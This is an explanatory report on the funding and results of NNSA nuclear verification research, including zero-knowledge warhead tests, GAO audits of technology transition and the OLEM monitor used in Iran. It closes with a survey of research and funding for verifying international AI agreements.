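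The Academies found neither that comparison nor an estimate of how many people the laboratories need. DNN R&D told them that its measures were not meant for comparing consortia or setting a threshold for success. The National Science Foundation has its university research centers compare their results with those of earlier centers. The Academies still thought the consortia were largely meeting the need for trained people in relevant fields. One exception was nuclear test monitoring, where AFTAC worried about the supply of experts. MTV did some seismology, but less than earlier programs had.

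### A flat image

CVT's researchers studied the conflict between proof and secrecy that Field Test 34 had measured in 1967. Radiation measurements can reveal a great deal about a warhead. In 1989 the Soviet Union let independent American scientists measure the gamma rays from one of its weapons at sea. The resulting publications are probably still the most precise public information about how a real weapon is built, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026).

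CVT's best-known work used an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a version for warheads in 2014, the year CVT began. The idea therefore probably predates the consortium's money, but the consortium helped pay to test it. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) credits CVT, the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory received CVT support, which appears to be an exception to the rule against funding laboratories.

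The method compares each warhead with a reference that both sides accept as real, such as one inspectors chose from a deployed missile. A beam of fast neutrons passes through the object to a set of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the detectors would normally record a highly secret shadow image. To prevent this, the host country privately exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, giving each one a count that the reference should bring up to the same total. If the object matches the reference, every detector ends with that total.

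In symbols, suppose that *N* is the agreed total and *r* is the count that the reference produces in one detector. The host preloads *N* − *r*. An object that produces a count of *x* then brings the total to

(*N* − *r*) + *x*

which equals *N* when *x* = *r*. Here is an example with *N* = 1,200 and invented values for two detectors.

| | Behind a thick part | Behind a thin part |
|---|---:|---:|
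| Count from the reference (*r*) | 300 | 700 |
| Secret preload (*N* − *r*) | 900 | 500 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Count from a fake (*x*) | 400 | 700 |
| Total for the fake | 1,300 | 1,200 |

Real counts of independent events like these vary at random, typically by about the square root of the expected count, or 35 for a count of 1,200. An inspector might therefore see 1,170 in one detector and 1,225 in another and learn nothing from the difference.

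The size of the variation doesn't reveal anything either. The variance (the square of the typical variation) of such a count equals its average, and the variances of two independent counts add up. The total variance is 900 + 300 = 1,200 for the thick part and 500 + 700 = 1,200 for the thin part, so the inspector could have produced the same data without a warhead.

The fake's total of 1,300 is 100 too high, or about 2.9 times the normal variation, which is suspicious but not conclusive. With ten times as many neutrons, the excess would be 1,000, or about nine times the normal variation of roughly 110. More neutrons make the test more sensitive without revealing more about a genuine warhead, provided the preloads are accurate.

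The host could try to cheat by preparing a fake preload to match a fake warhead. The inspector therefore decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object, including the reference. Suppose the host presents nine fakes alongside the one real reference, with nine fake preloads and one real one. The real preload has a 1 in 10 chance of landing on the reference, in which case everything matches. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the test might miss 10% of the time. The host's chance of escaping is

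0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19

or 19%. Three independent rounds would reduce it to 0.7%. A host who cheats also risks giving away secrets, because a mismatch leaves part of the shadow image visible.

### The Princeton experiment

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on five-centimeter cubes of aluminum and steel hidden under a hood. Their detectors were glass tubes of gel full of tiny droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet hard enough turns it into a visible bubble, and the researchers counted the bubbles in photographs. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. The team put seven tubes in a row behind the cubes, made ten exposures of each arrangement and added up the results, for an *N* of 1,191.

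They reduced each result to a single number, *T*, by squaring each detector's deviation from *N*, dividing that square by the expected variance, and adding up the seven values. A genuine object should give a *T* of around 7.

| Object under the hood | *T* | Chance that a genuine object would score this high |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Mirror image of the reference | 453 | Practically zero |
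| One steel cube added or removed | 133 and 88 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The genuine object passed, and three of the four fakes failed by a wide margin. The fourth, the aluminum substitution, was borderline. A rule strict enough to catch it would sometimes reject a genuine warhead, so the team suggested tightening the criterion or repeating the test.

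The experiment was also noisier than the ideal version because calibrating the detectors and measuring the reference both added uncertainty, bringing the variance to 2*N* + *r*. In the invented example above, that would raise the typical variation behind the thick part from 35 to 52, and the fake would stand out by a factor of only 1.9. An error in measuring the reference could also leak information if the host used the same measurement to prepare preloads for many warheads. More careful measurements beforehand would reduce both problems.

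The test involved no nuclear material and only one viewing angle, and the method still depends on lining up each object precisely.

### Telling isotopes apart

A more basic weakness is that fast neutrons respond mainly to the amount of material in their path and much less to its isotopes. A country could keep its weapons-grade plutonium and submit an object of the same shape made of something less valuable. Princeton's researchers proposed using neutrons of several energies to help address this. MIT's researchers instead built their method around isotopes, with CVT money and support from the Stanton Foundation. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes the method.

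Each isotope absorbs gamma rays at particular energies, called resonances, and then re-emits them. In the MIT method, a beam with a wide range of energies passes through the warhead, and the isotopes inside remove some of the gamma rays at their resonances. The rest of the beam strikes a foil containing the same isotopes, which re-emits gamma rays that remain at those energies. Detectors measure only the gamma rays coming from the foil. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the weaker the foil's signal at that isotope's resonances.

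The host keeps the foil's composition secret. In simplified form, the strength of one signal is

*S* = *f*(*X*) × e^(−*μD*)

where *D* is the amount of the isotope in the warhead, *μ* is how strongly it absorbs, and *f*(*X*) depends on the secret thickness *X* of the foil. The inspector measures *S* but can't work out *D* without knowing *f*(*X*). If the foil stays the same, however, *f*(*X*) cancels out when the inspector compares two objects, and equal signals mean equal amounts of the isotope.

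Vavrek and colleagues used plates of depleted uranium as a stand-in for a warhead and made fakes by replacing the uranium with lead of the same mass per unit area. An object failed the test if its measurement differed from the genuine object's by more than three standard deviations, or three times the typical random variation. The all-lead fakes differed by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 standard deviations, and a fake with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. A second measurement of the genuine object differed from the first by 1.7, so it passed. Measuring each object took about an hour.

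Real warheads are roughly 3 to 18 times as thick, in mass per unit area, as the objects in this test, so measuring them with the same equipment would take far too long. The researchers estimated that a dedicated facility with a much stronger beam and 30 detectors instead of three would cost about $5 million. It could check a uranium weapon from one angle in 15 to 20 minutes, but the most difficult plutonium design would take about five hours.

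The Princeton method protects secrets better, but the MIT method catches more kinds of fakes. With the Princeton method, an inspector who examines a genuine warhead sees a flat image. With the MIT method, the inspector sees a spectrum that depends on the warhead's contents, so the warhead's owner has to trust that nobody can unscramble it. Vavrek and colleagues, who developed the MIT method, accept that it is not zero-knowledge.

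They also describe how an inspector might attack it. A single isotope produces several signals at different energies, and each gives the inspector another equation. With some simplifying assumptions, the inspector could have enough equations to solve for the amount in the warhead. To prevent this, they propose that the host put extra plates of the same materials, of unknown thickness, in front of the warhead. The inspector could then work out only the combined amount in the warhead and plates. The team left the plates out of the experiment to get a stronger signal, so it did not test this protection.

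An inspector might also try to combine measurements into an image of the warhead. The MIT protocol calls for measuring each warhead from random angles, to catch fakes that contain the right materials in the wrong shape, but every angle adds information about the design. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms* is about reconstructing an object from such measurements. The host could make reconstruction harder by using a different foil for each angle.

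### From accelerators to portable equipment

MIT also developed a method that uses neutrons instead of gamma rays. Each isotope strongly absorbs slow neutrons at particular energies, called resonances. Higher-energy neutrons in a pulse travel faster and reach the detector first, so a dip in the count at a particular arrival time indicates a particular isotope. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) tested the method in computer simulations that included a hollow sphere. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reported a successful experiment in 2019, again with a secret foil to scramble the data.

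The next step was to make the equipment small enough for an inspection. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a team that included MIT researchers built a system with a commercial neutron generator only two meters from the detector. *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (Zalavadia, Klein et al., 2026) reports the system's results on real nuclear material. The team estimated the enrichment of a uranium foil at 94.6%, plus or minus 4.8 points, compared with a true value of 93.2%, and correctly identified a plutonium sample as reactor-grade. Each result took about two hours. However, the team underestimated the total amount of uranium by about 25%.

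DNN R&D paid for this work, and a separate NNSA award supported the MIT researchers. The award was probably MTV's, since MIT students presented similar instruments at MTV's 2024 workshop and a Princeton student was measuring the output of the same model of generator.

These measurements record a full spectrum, which again raises the problem of trusting the electronics. A modern chip is hard to check because it has millions of parts too small for X-rays to resolve. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) replaced the digital equipment with about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, that are large enough to X-ray or take apart. Their circuit counts neutrons only within agreed time windows and displays the total on a row of lights.

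To test the circuit, they measured one window where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons and another where it does not, then divided the first count by the second. More uranium-235 means a lower ratio. Highly enriched uranium gave 0.372 ± 0.008, and depleted uranium, standing in for a fake, gave 0.482 ± 0.016. The difference is about six standard deviations:

(0.482 − 0.372) / √(0.008² + 0.016²) ≈ 6

A foil of partly enriched uranium, placed in front of both objects, played the part of the secret foil.

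The host also needs to know that the inspectors haven't rigged the device to leak secrets. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply several copies and the host takes apart all but two. With ten copies, the inspectors would have a 2.2% chance of getting two rigged ones through. However, this doesn't settle how to certify the detector, cables and neutron generator. The team also hasn't tested the circuit on plutonium or on fakes with the wrong shape, and it had to leave out some data because the generator's output was unstable.

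Other researchers have proposed using 1980s computers, which are easier to inspect than modern ones. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* proposes analyzing encrypted measurements with a neural network. Kowitt and colleagues cite a recent zero-knowledge study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a modest sign that the open American research has attracted interest in China, which might one day have to accept these methods.

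None of the experiments here used a real warhead. Vavrek and colleagues wrote in 2017 that universities could not take the work much further without the weapons laboratories, which have the nuclear material and the classified designs. By 2026 the MIT group had a weapons laboratory as a partner for the nuclear material, but not yet for the designs.

### Stable money and fixed topics

The warhead research supports the case for long awards. A five-year award lasts about as long as many doctorates, and several students at MTV's 2024 workshop had started their programs in 2019 or earlier. The MIT group worked on resonance methods from CVT's time until 2026, and NNSA supported the work at the beginning and end of that period. The Academies agreed that five years of secure funding gives universities the stability that early-stage research needs. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency set up two university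 alliances in 2020, partly on the same model.

Long awards also make it harder to change research topics. The Academies pointed out that in a field like data science, an important new topic may appear after DNN R&D has fixed a consortium's topics. They recommended letting consortia take up new subjects partway through an award. The current awards began in three different years, so NNSA now has more frequent chances to add a topic. It has not used them to bring back arms control.

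The Academies also worried that the model concentrates money in a few universities that often already work together, and so misses good ideas from others. The current membership is fairly broad, with 38 universities holding 52 places in the four consortia. But MIT, North Carolina State, Tennessee and Texas A&M each belong to three. A university outside the consortia has few other ways to get DNN R&D money.

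The most serious criticism may be that nobody tracks what becomes of the research. NNSA's plans describe basic research moving from the consortia to the national laboratories, and its nonproliferation chief said in 2024 that the laboratories take over once the universities have developed a concept. But DNN R&D told the Academies that it does not specifically track this. The neutron-resonance work appears to have moved to the laboratories this way, though the only way to trace it is to read the acknowledgments in the papers. The Academies recommended that DNN R&D start recording what the laboratories and industry adopt.

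NNSA also has a political reason to keep the consortia, since one of its stated goals for them is to build broader support for nonproliferation funding. It told the Academies that members of Congress value university money for their districts, and that universities without an award lobby to expand the program. The consortia were therefore "very effective at raising the profile and visibility of the nonproliferation mission with Congress". This helps protect the university program from cuts, but a district benefits just as much from a forensics award as from an arms-control one.

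## How often does the research reach inspectors?

Nobody has a complete count. In the most detailed public count, 17 of 91 NNSA projects had produced something that a government agency or foreign partner was using, and only a few of those were clearly for inspectors. Nearly all of the others had advanced a technology or the science behind it, but their results had not reached users because the technology needed more work, no user wanted it, or the treaty that would require it did not exist.

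### Between TRL 4 and TRL 7

A detector at TRL 4 works on a laboratory bench. Before inspectors can rely on it, engineers have to make it withstand vibration, heat and humidity. They also have to test it at a working site and write software that inspectors can operate, and the country being inspected has to accept it. Many projects end during this stage, which officials call the "valley of death".

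The part of DNN R&D that looks for foreign weapons programs rarely funds anything above TRL 4. No rule sets this limit, but officials told the National Academies that congressional appropriators expect agencies with an operational need to pay for the later stages themselves. Those agencies often can't; AFTAC's budget, for example, is mostly for operations and maintenance. A handover that DNN R&D has planned with a military user for years can still fail because the Pentagon's budget process leaves it out. The satellite sensors are an exception, under a long-standing agreement with the Defense Department.

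A project is more likely to get through this stage if a champion, often the future user, can argue for money and arrange access to a plant or nuclear material. The work usually takes longer and costs more than planned. Test beds make trials cheaper but don't provide a customer.

### The 2017 audit

NNSA committed more than $1.1 billion to 511 research and development projects from FY2012 to FY2015. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to find out what happened to some of these projects. DNN R&D did not consistently track who used its results, so the auditors read project files and interviewed laboratory scientists and likely users.

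The study was limited to projects led by five large laboratories and, in most programs, to the best-funded quarter. The researchers sorted the remaining 134 projects into groups by features such as subject and status, and generally took two from each group, for a final sample of 91.

Of these 91 projects, 88 had advanced a technology or the science behind it, and the other three had only assessed uses for existing technology. Researchers had handed over the results of 33 projects to someone outside the team ("transitioned"), and 17 of those were in active use ("deployed").

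| Research area | Projects reviewed | Transitioned | Deployed | Share deployed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forensics | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| Ground-based explosion detection | 8 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Space-based explosion detection | 10 | 6 | 2 | 20% |
| International safeguards (NPAC) | 17 | 5 | 3 | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons and material security | 13 | 3 | 2 | 15% |
| Weapons development and material production | 17 | 3 | 2 | 12% |
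| Nuclear verification (NPAC) | 11 | 3 | 1 | 9% |
| Enabling capabilities | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **91** | **33** | **17** | **19%** |

The sample was not random, so 19% is not an estimate for all 511 projects. Projects with large budgets probably had a better chance of reaching users, which would make the true rate lower. But many of the 91 were still running, and some may have reached users later.

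GAO also defined deployment broadly, to include better nuclear data and a better understanding of seismic waves. Only the four NPAC projects, 4% of the sample, were clearly for inspections. The share rises to 8% with the three projects on ground-based explosion detection, whose users include the organization preparing to verify the nuclear test ban. NPAC's one deployed verification project was a counter for nuclear fuel, not warheads. The list also includes a DNN R&D project called "Warhead Monitoring Planning and Execution". GAO doesn't name its user, but no treaty required inspectors to monitor warheads in that way.

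The results of 55 projects had advanced but not left the project team, for three main reasons. Some were not ready, such as a gamma-ray camera at Oak Ridge that was still a laboratory prototype. Some were technologies that nobody had taken up, such as a hand-held neutron generator from Lawrence Livermore. Others were meant for a future need, such as a neutron imager for inspecting warheads under a treaty that didn't exist.

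Another 16 projects had transitioned but were not known to be in use. In 13 cases the new owner still had work to do. The Defense Department had received one instrument at a low readiness level and had to find the money to finish it.

### What later audits add

Congress wrote GAO's main recommendation into law in the defense authorization act for 2018, which requires NNSA to track what becomes of its projects other than basic research. By February 2018, DNN R&D had reviewed 441 projects and told GAO how many it considered transitioned or deployed. GAO closed the recommendation but did not publish those counts on its summary page.

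No count later than 2017 seems to be public, and the National Academies were still citing the 2017 figures in 2021. A separate GAO audit of the parent office dealt with managing costs and schedules over a program's life, not with who used the results. GAO's *Nonproliferation R&D* (2002) found that users were generally satisfied with NNSA's technologies, but that two of the program's three research areas had no process for identifying users' needs.

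### Why 94% and 19% can both be right

In FY2019, DNN R&D's own success rates were 94% for early proliferation detection and 100% for nuclear weapons and material security, well above the 80% the office expects. By contrast, in GAO's sample from a few years earlier, only two of 13 projects on nuclear weapons and material security had been deployed.

The two rates measure different things. DNN R&D counts a project as successful if it reaches its planned technology readiness level (TRL) by the end, while GAO looked at whether somebody was using the result. By DNN R&D's measure, a project meant to take an idea from TRL 2 to TRL 3 succeeds when the experiment works, even if nobody ever builds the instrument.

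A project's targets can also change, because NNSA lets managers revise the plan when the research turns up something unexpected, a practice it calls "progressive baselining". This is sensible for exploratory work, but a project could miss its original readiness goal and still meet the revised one. In 2017, GAO found that final reports did not compare results with the original targets. NNSA has since introduced a close-out report for each project and told the laboratories to document changes to the plan.

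Neither rate shows whether the research was worth the money. GAO cautioned that a higher deployment rate does not necessarily mean a better program, and an office could raise its rate by avoiding difficult problems.

### Ten tools from 54 projects

Suppose a government wants ten tools in use and its projects do as well as GAO's sample. It would need about

10 ÷ (17/91) ≈ 54 projects

Funding 54 projects would produce ten tools on average, but if each project succeeds or fails independently, the chance of getting at least ten is only slightly more than half. For a 90% chance, the government would need to fund about 75 projects.

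The estimate also depends heavily on which projects it is based on. One of NPAC's 11 verification projects succeeded, which implies that producing ten tools would take 110 projects. If one more had succeeded, the estimate would be 55.

The calculation is least reliable for treaties that don't exist yet. A warhead monitor can work perfectly and still count as undeployed because no inspector is allowed near a warhead. The projects' outcomes are also linked, since one treaty could create a use for many of them at once. If ten warhead tools are finished and there is a 10% chance that a treaty will require all of them in the next decade, one tool gets used on average, but there is a 90% chance that none will be used and a 10% chance that all ten will.

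Counting projects has another problem, because a single tool may depend on several of them. The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) is an example.

### How the enrichment monitor got to Iran

NNSA's *OLEM* (2016) traces the monitor to a disarmament agreement. Russia had agreed to dilute 500 metric tons of weapons uranium into reactor fuel, and *The Blend Down Monitoring System Demonstration at the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes the system that Los Alamos and Oak Ridge developed to monitor the process. According to *Technical solutions to nonproliferation challenges*, that system went into continuous operation at four Russian sites.

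The IAEA's older monitors mainly showed whether a plant was making highly enriched uranium. As the world's enrichment capacity grew, the agency wanted to measure the actual enrichment level continuously without adding many inspectors.

OLEM works from outside the pipe. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a particular energy, and a detector counts them. The count depends both on how enriched the gas is and on how much gas is in the pipe, so sensors also measure pressure and temperature, from which a computer works out the density. In simplified form, the enrichment is

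*E* = *k* × *R* / *ρ*

where *R* is the rate of gamma rays from the gas, *ρ* is the density of the gas and *k* is a constant for that kind of pipe. If the rate and the density both double, the enrichment hasn't changed. If the rate rises by half while the density stays the same, uranium that was at 3.67% is now at 5.5%.

In August 2014, Oak Ridge researchers measured the constant *k* for one size of steel pipe. *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe* (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016) reports that they ran uranium gas through a test loop at several pressures and five enrichment levels, from 0.71% (natural uranium) to 93.7%, and that *k* was consistent throughout. The design put the monitor on a high-pressure section of pipe, where the signal is stronger and plant operators have fewer commercial secrets to protect.

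The next step was testing in a working plant. The National Academies note that such tests are difficult in the United States because its commercial nuclear industry has shrunk. The enrichment company Urenco hosted tests in New Mexico and the Netherlands. It also took part in a trial of a related Los Alamos instrument, which was normally accurate to within 1% but had some jumps in its readings, according to *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP*. *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Ely, Lebrun and colleagues, 2014) reports that a field trial of OLEM prototypes was complete by October 2014, nine months before the Iran deal.

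The IAEA then did much of the work that often goes unfunded. James Ely, a physicist on leave from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), led the agency's team that turned the Oak Ridge prototype into a small production run, according to PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026). *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) explains that the team added the IAEA's standard physical and data security, which let inspectors tell whether anyone had opened the sealed boxes or the tubing between them.

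After Iran and six other countries agreed to the nuclear deal in July 2015, the IAEA sped up work it had already planned and had monitors in place at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by January 2016. Samples from Natanz had taken three weeks or more to produce a result, mostly because they had to be shipped to Austria. The monitors gave readings in real time, but inspectors still took some samples because laboratory analysis is more precise.

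The monitor continued to need support, and NNSA was still handling its maintenance in 2017. Uranium deposits also build up inside the pipe and emit the same gamma rays as the gas, which makes the readings less certain. PNNL has built a successor that measures the gas and the deposits separately, and took it to a British test site in August 2025. The National Academies wrote in 2023 that new technologies must be "operationalized and then sustained".

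OLEM could show whether Iran was keeping to the 3.67% enrichment limit, but it couldn't prevent the deal from breaking down. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran exceeded the limit the following year.

### Who finishes the work

The IAEA wanted OLEM before the Iran deal and would have wanted it for ordinary safeguards even without the deal. Part of the job of NPAC's safeguards office is also to finish such tools. Warhead verification has no user who would want its tools without a treaty, and no similar office to finish them.

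| Stage | IAEA safeguards | Warhead verification |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the need | IAEA, from its regular inspections | State Department, for treaties not yet negotiated |
| Early research | DNN R&D | DNN R&D, though less active by 2020 |
| Later development | NPAC's safeguards office | NPAC's verification office |
| Final engineering and approval | IAEA, with American help | No clear organization |
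| Use | IAEA inspectors | Defense Department inspectors, if a treaty allows it |

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency used to complete verification equipment, get it approved and prepare it for inspections. The National Academies could not identify a replacement for the agency in this role.

A replacement would help but would not be enough on its own, because each side of a treaty will want to set its own tests for a warhead monitor. Until the United States has a negotiating partner, an American office can prepare for those tests but cannot know exactly what they will be.

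The Academies consider the safeguards route more successful. GAO found that three of 17 safeguards projects were in use, compared with one of 11 verification projects, which is consistent with the Academies' view but hardly proves it. GAO's figures for ground-based explosion detection are more informative, since all eight projects had transitioned but only three were in use. This gap fits the Academies' finding that AFTAC has no partner to prepare new technology for operations.

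### What an unused tool is worth

Defenders of this research can reply that it is like insurance. A government pays for a warhead monitor so that it can sign a treaty if the chance arises, and the money isn't wasted just because the chance hasn't come yet. The work also trains people who can build something else quickly, as the laboratories' experts did for missile inspections in the 1980s. Some tools also have other uses. The neutron imager in GAO's sample was already collecting reference data on American warheads.

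The argument is good, but an option is valuable only if the government can use it in time. A prototype left at TRL 4 may need years of further work, and by then its designers may have retired and its parts may be obsolete. OLEM was ready within six months because it had been through field trials and the IAEA was already working on it. The argument therefore supports paying for the middle stage at least as much as it supports more early research.

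A rough calculation shows what the insurance argument requires. The warhead verification program received $5 million a year around 2020, or $50 million over a decade. If it has a 5% chance of making a treaty possible that otherwise would not be, the treaty has to be worth at least

$50 million ÷ 0.05 = $1 billion

to the United States. That is less than 4% of what NNSA requested for warheads in FY2027 alone, so the program could pass this test even if the odds were considerably worse. The 5% is invented, however, and the hardest part to estimate is how often equipment, rather than politics, would decide whether a treaty gets signed. The history of the test ban suggests that it would be rare.

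Without better evidence, almost any project could be defended as an option. NNSA could test such claims by following unused projects for ten years after they end, recording which later tools drew on them and where the researchers went. It could compare how long new equipment takes to build with and without earlier research. It could also run a drill, giving a laboratory the text of an imaginary treaty and a year to prepare with whatever is in storage. If the staff can't get a five-year-old prototype working, or find it easier to start again, the prototype had little value as an option. If the same people quickly build a better one, the value was in their expertise, and NNSA should spend more of the money on keeping them.

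## Who funds AI verification research now?

Philanthropies provide most of the traceable funding for research on verifying AI agreements between rival countries. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that the world had spent less than £15 million (roughly $20 million) on verification technology so far, and perhaps only £5–10 million. By comparison, NNSA's Nuclear Verification subprogram received $70.8 million in FY2025 alone.

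Milton runs Amodo, a British engineering company that works on AI verification, and he wants the British government to fund more of this work. He is open about this interest, and the known grants are consistent with his estimate.

Larger sums go to related subjects, such as making AI systems behave as intended or testing them for dangerous abilities. These are easy to confuse with AI verification because computer scientists also use "verification" to mean proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. A company might want such a proof even without an international agreement about AI.

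### What inspectors would have to show

Suppose two governments agree to test any AI model for dangerous abilities before training it with more than a set amount of computing. Training a leading model uses thousands of specialized chips for months and produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Each government would want evidence that the other was keeping to the limit, but neither would hand over its weights, data or code, because a rival could copy them.

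*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, divides verification into four checks, adapted from a framework used by the IAEA. Each check has a rough nuclear counterpart.

| What inspectors check | How a country could cheat | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Declared computing happened as described | Report a small training run but carry out a larger one | Misreporting the enrichment level |
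| Declared computing follows the rules | Declare a model honestly but skip a required test | Openly enriching above an agreed limit |
| Known data centers do nothing else | Train a second model on spare chips | Secret production at a declared plant |
| No large data centers are hidden | Move chips to an undeclared building | Iraq's undeclared program before 1991 |

A country that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If three checks each have a 90% chance of catching a violation and a fourth has a 20% chance, a country that exploits the fourth has only about a 20% chance of being caught. Funding research on one check could therefore add little if another remains easy to evade.

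The first two checks can be done without revealing a model. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a system in which the inspected country's hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint, for the data it uses. Later, the country brings the data to a secure data center that both sides oversee. The fingerprint shows whether the data are the originals, an agreed program tests them, and only the result leaves the building.

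The inspectors may also need to keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions beforehand could train the model to pass. Harack's system would therefore have to hide the test from the developer as well as the model from the inspectors.

### Six approaches

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, or "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

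In the first, AI chips would report on their own work. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Confidential computing lets several parties run an agreed program on data that they keep hidden from one another. Together, these features could let a chip sign a certificate identifying the code and data used to produce a model. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated part of this by inspecting code together and then running it on private data from several organizations.

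Harack thinks the method from the institute and its partners could be used at scale now for commercial models, but would not trust it to hold up against the United States or China. Baker and colleagues have similar doubts. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and AMD. Flaws in a chip's design often can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

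The second approach puts network taps, which are separate devices, on the connections between chips. The taps record a random sample of the traffic, and analysts look for anything that doesn't fit the declared work. Both sides could inspect the taps before installation, as with equipment for inspecting warheads. But tapping every connection would require new versions of some of the most advanced hardware in a data center, and analysts can't read encrypted traffic without the key.

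The third approach combines power meters or other sensors with reruns of the declared work. Inspectors choose random segments of a training run and repeat them on computers they trust. If a share *f* of the segments is fake and inspectors rerun *n* of them, the chance of missing every fake is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the segments are faked and inspectors rerun 60, the chance of missing every fake is about 5%. This optimistically assumes that rerunning a faked segment always exposes it. The same calculation may give slightly different results each time, so inspectors have to accept approximate matches. Researchers are still looking for ways to detect data designed to exploit this tolerance.

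The sensors estimate how much computing a data center has done in total, to show whether the declared work accounts for all of it. With a 5% margin of error, 10,000 chips in a 200,000-chip data center could be doing undeclared work. Running for three months, those chips alone would meet Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale AI development.

The other three approaches rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These need little new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, so a project on that scale would be hard to keep secret. However, a government could limit knowledge of the project to a small, closely watched group, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the work.

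Baker and colleagues conclude that whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance soon, but that countries could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems.

### How long the work would take

The main text of Baker and colleagues' paper gives an order for the work but no overall timetable. Researchers would first develop the methods and run pilot programs. The best available attackers, possibly including intelligence agencies, would then try to defeat the methods. Manufacturing and installation would come last. Some methods might need a device for every chip, which means millions of devices.

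Harack expects a robust system to take "a few years of research, engineering, and policymaking". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses "1–2 years" as one of its feasibility ratings and recommends starting early on work that has to be done in sequence. These are informed guesses, and they may be optimistic, since NNSA and its British partners spent six years on a portal monitor for nuclear material and still didn't have a complete system.

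### Money for checks between rivals

Baker and colleagues identified two funders of this kind of work. In 2024 the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $4.1 million for research on Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, secure devices attached to AI chips that could check how people use the chips or block forbidden uses. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced that it expected to provide $2–10 million for hardware security mechanisms, only some of which are for verification.

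That adds up to between $6.1 million and $14.1 million, consistent with Milton's estimate. There are only a few donors. Longview also supports the RAND center that produced the paper, though RAND says its donors have no influence on its findings.

Milton estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on AI verification, on fewer than a dozen projects. At £200,000 a year each for salary and equipment, they would cost £3 million a year, so total funding below £15 million is plausible for a field this young.

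Amodo is building one of the pilots in Sheffield, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips and a second system that repeats the recorded work. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, such systems might check, for example, whether chips are only running finished models rather than training new ones, or whether a company is using a model that has passed agreed tests. Amodo says it needs governments and AI developers to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. Arms-control researchers at NNSA have had the same problem.

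The startup Lucid Computing is running a test bed at a government-funded research institute in Europe, on computers the institute uses for its ordinary work. Institute staff plan the attacks on the system, and Lucid does not see the plan in advance. Before testing begins, both parties agree on how to publish the results, according to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*.

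### Grants for related subjects

Britain has several programs related to AI verification. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million through its Scaling Trust program. The grants were for projects lasting 3 to 18 months, with a deadline in March 2026. ARIA wants to help AI agents, software that acts on someone's behalf, negotiate and cooperate securely (ARIA 2026). Some results might help governments verify each other's claims, but that is not the program's purpose.

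ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 smaller projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each, including "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification" at the University of Manchester. ARIA also funded work from April 2025 to September 2026 on checking AI safety without exposing private data, according to the University of Birmingham's *Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification*, which gives no amount. This research could be useful for an international agreement. The larger Safeguarded AI program concerns mathematical proofs about AI systems and the software they write, with possible applications such as hardware security (ARIA).

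Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The fund has £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the grants website Granted AI. Canada contributes to the fund, and the four Canadian projects receive up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The institute has shown an interest in verification through its work with OpenMined and Anthropic, but in August Milton was still urging it to set up a verification team.

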